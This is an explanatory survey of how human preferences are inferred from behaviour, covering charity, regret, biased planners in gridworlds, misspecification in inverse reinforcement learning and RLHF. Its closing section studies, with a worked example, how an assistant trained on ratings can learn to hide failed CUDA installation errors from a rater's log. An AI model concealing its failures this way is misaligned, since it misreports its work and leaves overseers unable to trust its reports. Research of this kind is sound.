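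The principle of charity favours the reading that Alice wants money in the poker hand, because the odds make it sensible for her to think she is winning. It also rules out the reading that she always does the opposite of what she wants. But assuming only that she is rational would be too charitable, because it would imply that she wants everything she does, including her blunders. Davidson avoided this by also asking interpreters to find other people's values reasonable by the interpreters' own standards. That makes the principle risky where social pressure is strong, because an interpreter who thinks everyone should donate will easily believe that the woman at the door gave because she wanted to.

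Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem to David Hume's eighteenth-century observation that facts about what is the case do not imply what ought to be the case without a further premise. They treat behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". The comparison only partly fits. Whether Alice wants Bob seems to be a question of fact, and an "ought" enters only when someone concludes that a helper should give her what she wants. But to identify her wants, the analyst has to decide which of her actions were mistakes, which means judging them against a standard that her behaviour does not supply.

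### Regret

Observation cannot establish a normative assumption, so people can only ask whether it gives acceptable answers. One possible assumption is that people are sincere when they express regret, meaning the feeling rather than the lost reward that computer scientists measure.

Suppose Alice wins the hand and looks dismayed. If her dismay is sincere, she wanted to lose. This settles her motive but not her reasoning. She might have called because she believed Bob had the tens, or she might have expected to win and called by mistake. Her regrets can help show which. According to *Normative assumptions*, people learn what they value mostly from regretting outcomes, and learn that they are partly irrational from regretting their decisions, as when someone asks herself why she didn't stop to think.

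Manners often require people to show regret they don't feel, or to hide regret they do. A gracious winner says she is sorry, and a boy who unwraps a dull present in front of his aunt says he is delighted. An analyst who believed them would be wrong about both. Customs also differ between cultures, so an observer who knows only his own may mistake courtesy for sincere regret. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (2026) argues that culture affects how people express an emotion and, separately, how observers interpret it, and tests language models on both using 5,250 events from 15 countries.

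### Agreement among observers

We could also assume that observers are right about someone when nearly all of them agree. For instance, everyone calls it a bias that people in the experiment offered more for goods after thinking of a high number, because almost nobody argues that people truly value paying prices close to numbers they have just heard.

*Normative assumptions* imagines two variations. In the first, the seller insults or compliments the buyer, and she pays more after a compliment. In the second, the exchange is also broadcast to the world. The post expects that insults and compliments would change the price, though nobody ran the experiment. It would class the effect of the random number as a bias, the effect of the public insult as perfectly rational, and the effect of the private insult as somewhere in between. It explains the difference by the stories people tell about themselves,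 in which pride and reputation matter and random numbers do not.

On this view, a choice that would otherwise count as a mistake can count as a preference when other people are watching. That makes sense if the buyer cares about her dignity. But the same reasoning would count a citizen's praise for a ruler he fears as perfectly rational. It may well be, but an observer could then forget to ask what the citizen thinks of the ruler.

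Agreement is also weak evidence when observers influence each other or feel the same pressure. In Solomon Asch's experiments, all the actors chose the same wrong line. Polling several language models may not avoid this problem. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) studied six models that work in groups and found that they conform in ways that resemble people seeking acceptance or avoiding conflict. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if each model answered before seeing the others' answers, though they might still share mistakes from similar training.

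Observers from different cultures may disagree about a person's motive. In a 1984 comparison, Joan Miller found that Americans more often explained an action by the person's character, while Indians gave more weight to the circumstances. An American observer would therefore be more likely to say that the woman who gave five dollars at her door is generous, and an Indian observer that she gave because a collector was standing in front of her. The first explanation attributes the gift to her preferences, and the second to social pressure. Miller attributed the difference to ideas about what a person is, not to differences in information, so giving both observers more facts about the woman might not make them agree.

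### Signs of lying

People who claim values they don't hold often hesitate or grimace, much as they do when they lie about facts. Engineers could therefore train a lie detector on statements of fact, where they know who was lying, and then apply it to statements about what people want, which they can't check directly. This method relies on the normative assumption that people show similar signs when they lie about wants and about facts.

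The method doesn't rely on people to label lies about values, which is an advantage because the labellers might also be dishonest or mistaken. But it detects only lies that the speaker knows are lies. A man who sincerely thinks of himself as an animal lover, and never notices how he treats his dog, will pass. Fear can cause the opposite error. A woman who tells a pollster that she opposes the ruler may stammer because the truth is dangerous, while a neighbour who has praised the ruler every day for twenty years does so without hesitating. Such a detector is particularly ill-suited to poker, since Alice and Bob have both practised hiding what they think.

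### A person's own mental models

*Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* treats regret, honest statements and the other evidence as ways of reaching something more basic, the everyday judgements people make in their heads. These are usually fragments, such as "he's being silly" or "you won't get a promotion with that attitude", which a person thinks of, uses and forgets. The proposal is to collect these fragments and build an account of the person's preferences from them, even though they often contradict each other.

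An analyst could look for the fragments directly in the brain, infer them from regret and surprise, or trust what people say in circumstances that favour honesty. In the post's example, a sober, relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer is more likely to be truthful than an insecure employee speaking on stage in front of the whole office. But to choose such circumstances, the analyst must already have a view about when people are honest. The analyst must also be sure the person believes that what she tells the computer will stay private.

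Privacy would not remove social pressure that has already shaped the fragments. Armstrong expects that a thought such as "I should help them", about a drowning swimmer, divides further into "they should be helped" and "I should get the credit". A helper that rescued the swimmer itself would satisfy only the first. To discount the wish for credit, an analyst would need another assumption, because the person may value admiration for its own sake.

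In the discussion below *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a critic objected that the plan is circular, because learning the assumptions people use to judge each other requires interpreting what goes on in their heads, which is the original problem. Armstrong agreed that extracting people's assumptions is no easier than extracting their preferences, but he thought neither was insoluble. He added that knowing how people interpret each other would help with everyone, whereas knowing Alice's values helps only with Alice. The critic still found this the most promising approach to learning values, but warned that shared judgements can be wrong. If everyone thinks Alice wants money but would change their minds after reflection, a machine that copies their first impression will be mistaken too.

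### What language models have picked up

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people explain each other's behaviour, so they may have absorbed many of these assumptions. Liu, Geng and colleagues tested this on models from 2024 in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (2025). In one task, a person chose one of several sets of objects, and the model had to infer what she liked. The inferences of OpenAI's GPT-4o correlated at 0.97 with those of human judges.

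In another task, the models predicted which of two gambles people would choose, and the researchers compared the predictions with people's choices in almost 10,000 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average, while people's choices had a correlation of only 0.48. When asked to predict what monkeys would do, the model gave answers that were less rational and closer to what people had done.

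The two results fit together, because earlier psychological studies had found that people also interpret others as if they were rational. The models appear to have learned how people explain behaviour rather than how they behave. This is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on shared human judgement. People consistently agree about how to interpret others' choices between gambles, but they expect too much rationality, so they predictably mistake errors for preferences.

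Newer models may differ. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several generations of models tasks that psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. As the models became more advanced, their answers became more like people's in tasks about preferences, but were often rational in tasks about beliefs. The study tested how the models themselves answer, and they might still describe other people accurately. But if such a model predicted that Alice would judge Bob's cards the way it does, it would infer that she was playing for money.

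Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested motives more directly. They used a formula from psychology for what a speaker gains when a listener follows her advice:

value to the speaker = λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × speaker's gain

λ measures benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). A sensible listener considers why the speaker is recommending something, and trusts the recommendation less if λ is low and the speaker earns a commission. The researchers told the models who was recommending a product, from a stranger to a lover, and how much that person stood to earn, from nothing to $1,000. Models that answered without extended reasoning discounted the advice much as people do, with correlations above 0.9. Models built for extended reasoning matched people less well, with correlations of 0.64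 to 0.87.

The researchers then gave models 300 sponsored advertisements from YouTube videos. The correlation with the formula's predictions fell below 0.2, although it rose substantially when the instructions pointed to the speaker's intentions and incentives. The models could evidently weigh a motive when someone pointed it out, but often failed to amid the other details of a real advertisement, and social pressure is also rarely pointed out.

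A model's explanations can also depend on its size. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) asked three of Meta's Llama models to explain why people succeeded or failed. The smallest model more often chose luck or the difficulty of the task, while the largest more often chose causes within the person. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that models make societies look more alike than they are. In 16 societies, asking in the local language instead of English reduced this underestimate of variation by 22% to 69%, depending on the model. A model that underestimates how much norms vary will sometimes mistake obedience to an unfamiliar norm for a personal taste.

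### Whether there is a rational Alice inside

All these methods assume that a person has true preferences behind her mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt this in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. In their view, this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

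In one experiment, researchers gave some students a coffee mug and asked what they would sell it for. The typical answer was $7.12. They asked other students how much money they would take instead of a mug, and the typical answer was $3.12. Both groups would go home with either a mug or some cash, so the difference looks irrational. But we can't tell from these answers whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

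Their main argument concerns Joe, who takes whichever food is at the front of a cafeteria counter, cream cake or fruit. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but makes no errors of reasoning, knows every relevant fact and has complete self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not determine which matters more, and there is no known rule of logic for weighing them. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he makes no mistake if he takes it. Joe would then have no fixed preference between cake and fruit that removing his errors could reveal.

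The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends the economists' approach. He regards a preference as a judgement about which option is better, all things considered, and such a judgement should not depend on where the cake stands. Infante and colleagues reply that Hausman does not claim that sound reasoning can rank every pair of options. Where it can't, Joe contradicts no judgement by following the display. If we insisted that a truly rational person must always have a ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, and we would learn nothing about Joe from it.

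Another defence identifies the inner agent with the reflective system 2, as Kleinberg and colleagues did for people scrolling through a feed. Infante and colleagues answer that the reflective system probably evolved later, to help the automatic one when it ran into difficulty. They see no obvious reason to expect the reflective system to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

When people reflect and change their minds, their new preference is not necessarily what they wanted all along. The statistician Leonard Savage once chose between gambles in a way that broke his own theory of rational choice. He rewrote them as a lottery with numbered tickets, consulted his feelings about the new version, and decided that one of his original choices had been an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they doubt that it was the only correct way to remove the conflict. Someone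 else might have started from the other choice and ended with the opposite preference.

Their objection does not apply to a household that pays more than it needs to for identical electricity. They accept that this is a mistake, because everyone agrees that a lower price for the same thing is better. They argue only that nobody has given a good reason to assume Joe has a preference, not that he lacks one. Alice may be in Joe's position. She may like both money and Bob without having settled which matters more tonight, and decide afterwards that she wanted whichever she got.

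Infante and colleagues offer a more modest aim, which they call *regularisation*, for people who must choose on someone else's behalf. Suppose a doctor treating an unconscious patient has the patient's answers to a survey about health risks, and the answers conflict. The doctor can make them consistent in order to choose a treatment, without claiming to have found what the patient really wanted. This resembles Armstrong's view that preferences are partly a matter of how we choose to interpret people. Armstrong still hopes to choose an interpretation that people would endorse, while Infante and colleagues suggest that economists could also stop looking for preferences and respect people's choices.

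Respecting choices is harder when an audience changes them. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel to separate the things a person chooses between from the conditions in which she chooses, such as the position of the cake. Their basic rule counts only preferences that stay the same when the conditions change. The woman who gives to collectors at her door also throws away the charity's letters. If the collector's presence is a condition, her choices conflict, and the rule cannot establish whether she prefers giving to keeping her money. Her choices do not conflict if his presence is part of what she is choosing, because refusing a man to his face is then a different act from ignoring a letter.

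## Simulated planners in a gridworld: learning goals and biases together

A woman sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Another branch of the shop was closer to her starting point, so if she had wanted a donut all along, she walked further than she needed to. A friend would probably guess that she meant to eat at the café and gave in to temptation. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that can make the same inference.

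The planner had two familiar human failings built in, false beliefs and impatience, so the program did not have to learn from scratch how people plan. It inferred which combination of preferences and failings best explained an observed path.

### Biases written in advance

Their model of impatience is *hyperbolic discounting*, which reduces the value of a reward at delay d to

value now = reward / (1 + k · d)

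where k sets how impatient the person is. With an ordinary discount factor, two future rewards keep their order as they come nearer. Hyperbolic discounting can reverse the order. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 in 31 days is worth slightly more than $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day arrives, $100 at once is worth nearly twice as much as $110 tomorrow.

Suppose a donut is worth 10 to the woman and lunch at the café is worth 21. One donut shop is three steps away. A second is four steps away on the road to the café, which is two steps past it. With k = 1 per step, she values the nearest donut at 10/4 = 2.5 and the café at 21/7 = 3, so she sets out for the café. At the door of the second shop, she values the donut at 10 and the café at only 21/3 = 7, so she goes in. A *naive* planner does not foresee this change of mind, while a *sophisticated* planner does and takes a longer route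 that avoids the shop.

An observer who knew all this except the café's value to her could infer from her walk that it is between 17.5 and 30. If it were lower, she would have gone to the nearest shop, and if it were higher, she would have resisted the donut.

The program has much less information. It starts with many combinations of rewards, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of planner, treats them as equally likely, and calculates how well each predicts the walk. It then gives each explanation a probability, such as that she did not know the nearest shop was open, that she likes the second one better, or that she wandered in at random. The noise parameter cannot be negative, which rules out the explanation that she seeks what she likes least.

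In one example, the program infers a walker's preference from three walks. Two end at a donut shop, and one ends at a café after a long detour around the donuts. Although counting visits would favour donuts, the program gives a 59% probability that the walker prefers the café, because the detour makes sense as an attempt to avoid temptation. If its model of the walker leaves out hyperbolic discounting, the program infers a preference for donuts and treats the detour as noise.

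Nobody can check what an imaginary walker wants, so Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. They first showed 120 people a single walk by someone who had gone straight to the café twice before. These judges rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. Other judges, who didn't know about the walker's past choices, wrote their own explanations and more often mentioned false beliefs or a simple preference. The program's three best explanations were the same as theirs. Finally, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% thought the walker preferred the café.

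That last result is weak evidence of a majority, since 54% of 50 people is 27, which could easily happen by chance if the public were evenly divided. It still shows that many people don't just count choices. But agreement with human judges is a doubtful standard, because people tend to overestimate how rational others are. Evans and colleagues call finding a better standard a priority.

### Learning the planner from data

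A program of this kind can correct only for the biases that somebody has written into it. For example, a graduate student might start a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and miss the deadline because she underestimated the work. A program that knew only about hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and a helper might then delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again. The example comes from *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019), which describes attempts to learn the planner from data instead.

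They represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and returns a policy. Its design imitates *value iteration*, a standard planning method that repeatedly updates the value of each square from its reward and the value of the best square within reach. The network's steps contain adjustable numbers, so it can learn to plan badly in the same way as the person being observed. To reproduce the person's moves, an engineer can either hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

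The people were simulated, so the researchers knew what each one wanted. Each moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties, and could slip sideways on any move. One planned optimally, and the other five were biased: a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic one who looked only a few steps ahead, an overconfident one who underestimated the risk of slipping, and an underconfident one who overestimated it. Each of the six came in a version with Boltzmann noise and one without, and the program received 8,000 policies from each.

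Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that a demonstrator plans in the same way on every grid. That alone cannot exclude the sign flip, so they tried two further assumptions. The first was that the true rewards are known on some grids. They gave the program the rewards for 7,000 grids, and it learned the planner from those before inferring the rewards on the other 1,000. The second was that the demonstrator is close to optimal, and here they gave the program no rewards. They first trained the network on 7,000 policies from a simulated optimal agent, used it to make a first guess at the rewards, and then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

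For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate either an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent, then kept it fixed. They also tried an exact planner that assumed optimality and used no network. They scored each method by planning as well as possible for the rewards it had inferred and measuring what share of the highest possible true reward the plan earned. The table averages the results.

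| Model of the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumed Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network, learned without that start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner, assumed optimal | 96% | 48% | 72% |

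Learning the planner gave the best averages, but the optimal assumption did as well when there was no noise, and the Boltzmann assumption did nearly as well when there was. Much of the benefit of learning therefore came from finding out how noisy the demonstrator was, rather than how she was biased. The clearest exceptions were the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. The program that had seen known rewards scored about 99% on both, against 77% and 75% for the Boltzmann assumption.

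The exact planner's results explain why Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed. The planner treated every demonstrator as optimal but still averaged 95% on the five biased demonstrators without noise. A biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square has shown where it is, and a helper needs little else to score well on these grids. Using an approximate network lowered scores more than being wrong about the bias did.

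For the optimal demonstrator, the paper's text reports a score of 86.2% for the method that adjusts the network and rewards together, but its table lists that score under a variant that adjusts them in turn and lists 88.5% for the joint method. The two versions average 85.0% and 86.4%, so no conclusion depends on which label is right.

### Better predictions, worse preferences

On new grids, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved, the program trained without the near-optimal start predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 64% for the one that started near optimal. But a helper that pursued the rewards inferred by the first program earned only 3% of the possible reward. Training had fitted the network and the rewards to the behaviour as a pair, and nothing in it forced the rewards to be right on their own.

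The score is the same for all twelve demonstrators, 2.6% with a margin of 3.7 points. The inferred rewards may have hardly depended on which demonstrator the program watched, or someone may have copied one figure down the column by mistake. The failure is not in doubt either way, because the variant that adjusted the network and the rewards in turn did no better without the near-optimal start, averaging −4%.

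The exact planner, by contrast, predicted only 26% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, partly because several moves are often equally good, but the rewards it inferred earned 98%. An engineer who chose between these programs by how well they predicted moves would reject the one that inferred the demonstrator's rewards best.

These results come from the networks of 2019, and Shah and colleagues expected their methods to improve as such networks did. Skalse and Abate credit them with pioneering the approach. Other researchers have learned narrower parts of a planner. In 2018, for example, Siddharth Reddy and colleagues showed that inferred rewards are more accurate when a person's mistaken beliefs about how her actions affect her surroundings are learned too. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues point out that both this work and a 2022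 method by Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan for handling people's systematic errors assume that a person's behaviour does not change over time.

### How wrong a planner may safely be

No model of a person will be perfect, whether an analyst writes it or a network learns it. Suppose her real planner is q, but the analyst assumes p. Given unlimited observations, he settles on a reward function R′ that explains her policy under his assumption:

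p(R′) = q(R)

Skalse and Abate call p *robust* to this mistake if R′ is equivalent to her true reward function R, whatever R is. They also require that p would lead to an equivalent reward function if p were correct, and that p could produce any policy that q produces. Two reward functions are equivalent in a weak sense if they have the same best policies, and in a strong sense if they rank all policies in the same order.

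The assumption of optimality is not even weakly robust to any mistake. An analyst who assumes optimality must conclude that the driver who switched between the bridge and the tunnel likes them equally.

The Boltzmann model is much more robust to wrong assumptions. It identifies the best policies correctly as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, even if her exact percentages follow a quite different formula. But it gets the whole ranking of policies right only if everything the analyst assumes, except the noise parameter β, is correct. The maximum-entropy model likewise recovers the whole ranking if its entropy weight is the only thing wrong.

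Even the weaker guarantee rests on the demanding assumption that a person takes her best action more often than any other. Someone who smokes every day and wishes she could stop does not meet it, so an analyst who assumes she is Boltzmann-rational will conclude that she is happy to smoke.

All three models also need the right discount factor and an accurate account of how actions lead to outcomes. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a small error in either can do a great deal of harm, though in 2023 they had presumed it would do little. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means the functions rank policies the same way, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means they are unrelated. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the inferred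 reward function roughly 0.5 away from the true one.

Potential shaping causes the trouble. Suppose a commuter's real discount factor is 0.90 and the analyst assumes 0.91. The analyst could give the café a potential of 1,000, and her home and office a potential of 0. The shaped rewards then add 0.91 × 1,000 = 910 when she enters the café and subtract 1,000 one step later, when she leaves. Discounted at 0.91, the later loss is 910, which cancels the gain, so the shaped rewards explain her behaviour as well as the plain ones. But the loss is only 900 when discounted at her real factor, so stopping at the café seems to be worth an extra 10. A helper that planned with her real factor might send her there whether or not she likes coffee.

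An analyst who preferred small numbers would not have chosen a potential of 1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible reward functions may avoid such cases, but the limits must not exclude what the person really wants.

Skalse and Abate also prove that if a planner's policy varies smoothly with the rewards, nearly opposite reward functions can lead to almost the same behaviour. For example, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who likes A more than B by 0.01 chooses A 50.25% of the time, and one who likes A less than B by 0.01 chooses A 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the record could reverse the inferred preference. In this example the reversal would hardly matter to the person, since she barely cares which she gets, but their measure of distance between reward functions ignores how strongly a person feels.

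### A more hopeful calculation

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also begin with a worst case. A person who may like low numbers or high ones chooses a number between 0 and 1. An analyst sees her choose 0.9 and concludes that she likes high numbers. But she could like low numbers and have a very strong bias towards numbers extremely close to 0.9. Her behaviour would then differ from the analyst's model only in that tiny interval, so the model would be almost perfect on average, yet his conclusion would be the opposite of the truth. The researchers prove that when the possible actions are continuous, such a person is always possible, whatever data the analyst has.

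They regard her as contrived, since her quirk falls exactly where the analyst happened to look. To exclude people like her, they assume that choices respond to rewards in a regular way called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads her to switch to vanilla. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average gap between real and assumed policies

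where c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the gap is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another. If the condition holds, every improvement in the model lowers the limit on the error.

Their experiments support this: in three small gridworlds, simulated walkers were short-sighted or underestimated the risk of slipping, and small biases led to small errors. The researchers then asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A program that assumed near-optimal play was wrong about where they were trying to land. The program's estimates improved steadily as the researchers mixed in more of a model trained to imitate the players.

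A slightly wrong discount factor can be ruinous in Skalse and Abate's paper but is nearly harmless in Hong and colleagues' because the analyst in the latter already knows more. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, and in their experiments only one number was unknown, either the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad. These restrictions rule out a café with a potential of 1,000. Skalse and Abate allow any reward for any step. They also object to squared distance as a measure of error, because two reward functions with tiny values of opposite signs are close by that measure but rank everything in reverse.

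Lunar Lander also has the advantage that the researchers knew where the players wanted to land. In most human activities the goal isn't known in this way, so an analyst who studies what people want from their work or their friends has no known goal to compare with his estimate.

### When a known bias is useful

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a perfectly rational person's preferences are often harder to infer than an irrational person's. In one of their gridworlds, a large prize lies beyond a hole in the ice and a smaller one lies close by. A rational walker goes around the hole to the large prize whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing, so an observer cannot tell from her route whether she values the smaller prize. A walker who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller prize if it is worth anything to her, so an observer who knows that she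 is short-sighted can tell.

The same thing happened in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. When the simulated driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing about which one it had. When it planned only three steps ahead, a reward function that strongly favoured speed made it leave the road to overtake. On average, watching the three-step driver reduced the observer's uncertainty by as much as ruling out two of the four reward functions.

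In randomly generated environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality they tested were, at some strength and with enough data, more informative than rational behaviour. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, in which losses weigh more than gains. Many other strength settings made inference harder.

All this requires the observer to know the bias. In the work by Chan and colleagues, an observer who wrongly assumed ordinary Boltzmann noise often did worse than if he had ignored the behaviour and kept his initial guesses. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, the same assumption still earned 80% of the reward. Different scoring may explain part of the gap. Chan and colleagues penalised an observer heavily for being confident and wrong, while Shah and colleagues measured only whether the inferred rewards led a helper to good squares.

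An observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength usually did better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon, hurt inference less than ignoring short-sightedness.

Chan and colleagues used simulations because testing a method on real people requires knowing what those people really want. A researcher can find that out only by assuming something about how they behave or how honestly they report their wishes. If that assumption is wrong, a method that makes the same mistake may pass the test.

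### Watching someone who is still learning

A woman who joins a film service may try documentaries and comedies before she discovers that she likes thrillers best. Her early choices are poor evidence of her tastes, because she does not yet know them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what can be learned by an observer who sees all her choices but not how much she enjoys them.

They first assume only that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero as she learns. The observer can then find her favourite simply by guessing each time that her last choice was the best one. His guesses repeat her choices one step late, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following them is at most 1 more than the limit on her own total loss.

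An observer cannot in general learn anything about a viewer's preferences beyond her favourite. Suppose she watches a thriller every night. She has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 to her and everything else is worth 0, or if she likes all films equally. Her choices are the same in both cases, so the observer's estimate of her rewards will be far off in at least one case, however long he watches. A service that removed its thrillers would want to know which case was true, but it could not learn this from her viewing record.

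The observer has a better chance of learning her preferences if she is Boltzmann-rational and only her estimates of the rewards improve. She still occasionally chooses films she likes less, and how often she does so shows how much less she likes them. The observer counts how often she has chosen each option and converts the frequencies into rewards, as with the 88% who chose A. Suppose she chooses thrillers over comedies half the time for her first 100 films, and 88% of the time after that. After 1,000 films her overall share is 84%, which implies that she likes thrillers more by 1.67 if β is 1. After 10,000 films the estimate is 1.96, close to the 1.99 that the 88% rate implies.

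Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method works in general. If the errors in her estimates add up to about √T over T choices, the observer's errors add up to only slightly more, so his average error falls towards zero. A similar result holds for sequences of decisions, with errors weighted most heavily in the situations she meets often. The observer must know β, and she must have tried every option. The researchers leave open whether an equally good guarantee exists for predicting the choice probabilities she eventually settles on.

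Their learner also learns more reliably than most people do, because her estimates approach the truth and her noise never changes. A viewer who settled on comedies because she gave up on thrillers after one bad film would fit neither model, and the observer would conclude that she likes comedies best.

### A demonstrator with an audience

None of these demonstrators faced social pressure, but the assumptions behind each method imply how social pressure would affect that method. Suppose a man wants a donut for lunch but works in an office full of health enthusiasts, so he takes a longer route to the vegetarian café to avoid being seen by colleagues near the donut shop.

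The man wants the donut but fears being seen with it. The program by Evans and colleagues would probably describe him instead as a sophisticated planner who wants café food and knows he can't resist donuts. An analyst could give the model a penalty for being seen, then look for walks he took alone. On a Sunday, with no colleagues around, he would go straight into the donut shop, whereas a man avoiding temptation would still take the detour.

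The network that learns from known rewards could in principle learn to discount pressure, if the analyst knew what the man liked on some occasions when his colleagues were present. But its only inputs are a map and a set of rewards, so it would also need an input for who was watching. If the known cases came from his weekends, the network would learn how he plans in private, and the method would then infer from his weekday lunches that he likes salad. Starting the network as a near-optimal planner would not solve the problem either. That start assumes he goes where he wants to go, and a high reward for the café explains his lunches so well that training would change the network little.

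For the Boltzmann model, Skalse and Abate's condition marks the point at which an analyst who ignores pressure gets people's favourite wrong. In the earlier example, people disliked A by 1 but felt a pressure of 3 towards it, so 88% chose A in public and the analyst would wrongly infer that they preferred it. With a pressure of only 0.5, 38% would choose A. The analyst would still see that people preferred B, but would underestimate by how much. An imperfect allowance for pressure also helps, in keeping with the hopeful result of Hong and colleagues. If the analyst allowed for a pressure of 2 when it was really 3, he would infer that people were indifferent between A and B, which is wrong but closer to the truth than inferring that they preferred A by 2.

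Pressure of a known strength could even be informative, like the biases that Chan and colleagues studied. Suppose one man likes donuts more than salad by 6 and another by 8. In private, both choose donuts more than 99% of the time, and an observer would need to watch thousands of lunches to tell them apart. The first man chooses donuts 27% of the time under a pressure of 7 towards salad, and the second 73%. But an observer who misjudged the pressure by 2 would mistake one man for the other.

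A newcomer who is still learning raises a different problem. In his first week at the office, the man eats donuts. By the second month, he has learned what his colleagues think of donuts and eats only salad. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' methods rely on his later choices, on the assumption that he has been finding out what is best for him. That is correct if rewards include his colleagues' approval. But an observer who wants to know what he likes to eat should give more weight to the first week, before he knew what the others would think, unless he spent that week finding out that he doesn't much like donuts.

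## People who rate AI answers: what their comparisons reveal

Companies that train chat assistants on people's ratings cannot look up what the raters want, as researchers can with a demonstrator they simulate. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an assistant to assess her business plan and gets two answers, one praising the plan and one pointing out that it leaves no money for rent. If she rates the praise higher, she may enjoy being praised, or she may believe that the rent is covered.

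### From comparisons to a reward model

The usual training method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Engineers then train a neural network, called a *reward model*, to score answers so that the gaps between its scores match people's choices. They then adjust the assistant by trial and error so that its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

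When engineers fit scores to the ratings using the Bradley-Terry formula, they assume that a rating reflects what the rater values. Later training treats these scores as correct, so it rewards the assistant for exploiting any error in them.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a proof that, if the assumption holds, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every possible sequence of events, up to an added constant. What remains unknown does not affect which policy is best, as with potential shaping.

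The scores don't show why people preferred an answer. They also hide disagreements, because engineers usually pool the ratings of many people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that this pooling is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which takes into account how each person ranks the options but not how strongly they feel. If six raters in ten find a joke mildly amusing and the other four find it deeply offensive, the answer with the joke gets the higher score.

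### An error the rater never sees

Raters often judge work that they can't fully observe. In Lang and colleagues' main example, an assistant installs drivers for a graphics card and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages, so if the CUDA installation fails, the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after installing the drivers.

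The rater gains 1 point from the drivers and another 10 from a working CUDA, and loses 5 if the installation fails. Suppose she loses 1 more if the assistant hides the failure, and that when the log doesn't mention CUDA, she thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it.

| What happened | True value | Value to someone who sees only the log |
|---|---|---|
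| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |
| Assistant stopped after the drivers | 1 | −2 |

The rater prefers the log with the hidden error to the one with the visible error because she thinks the assistant may not have tried the installation. If half of all installations succeed, an assistant that leaves errors visible earns 3.5 points on average. One that hides them earns 3 but appears to earn 4.5, so with these numbers training favours hiding unless the rater thinks the chance that a log without a visible error hides one is above five in six.

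More suspicion can make training worse. Suppose only one installation in ten would succeed, so the assistant should stop after the drivers. If the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, she values stopping at −4.4 points. An attempt that leaves errors visible averages −2.5, so training favours attempting an installation that will probably fail, because its log shows that nothing is hidden.

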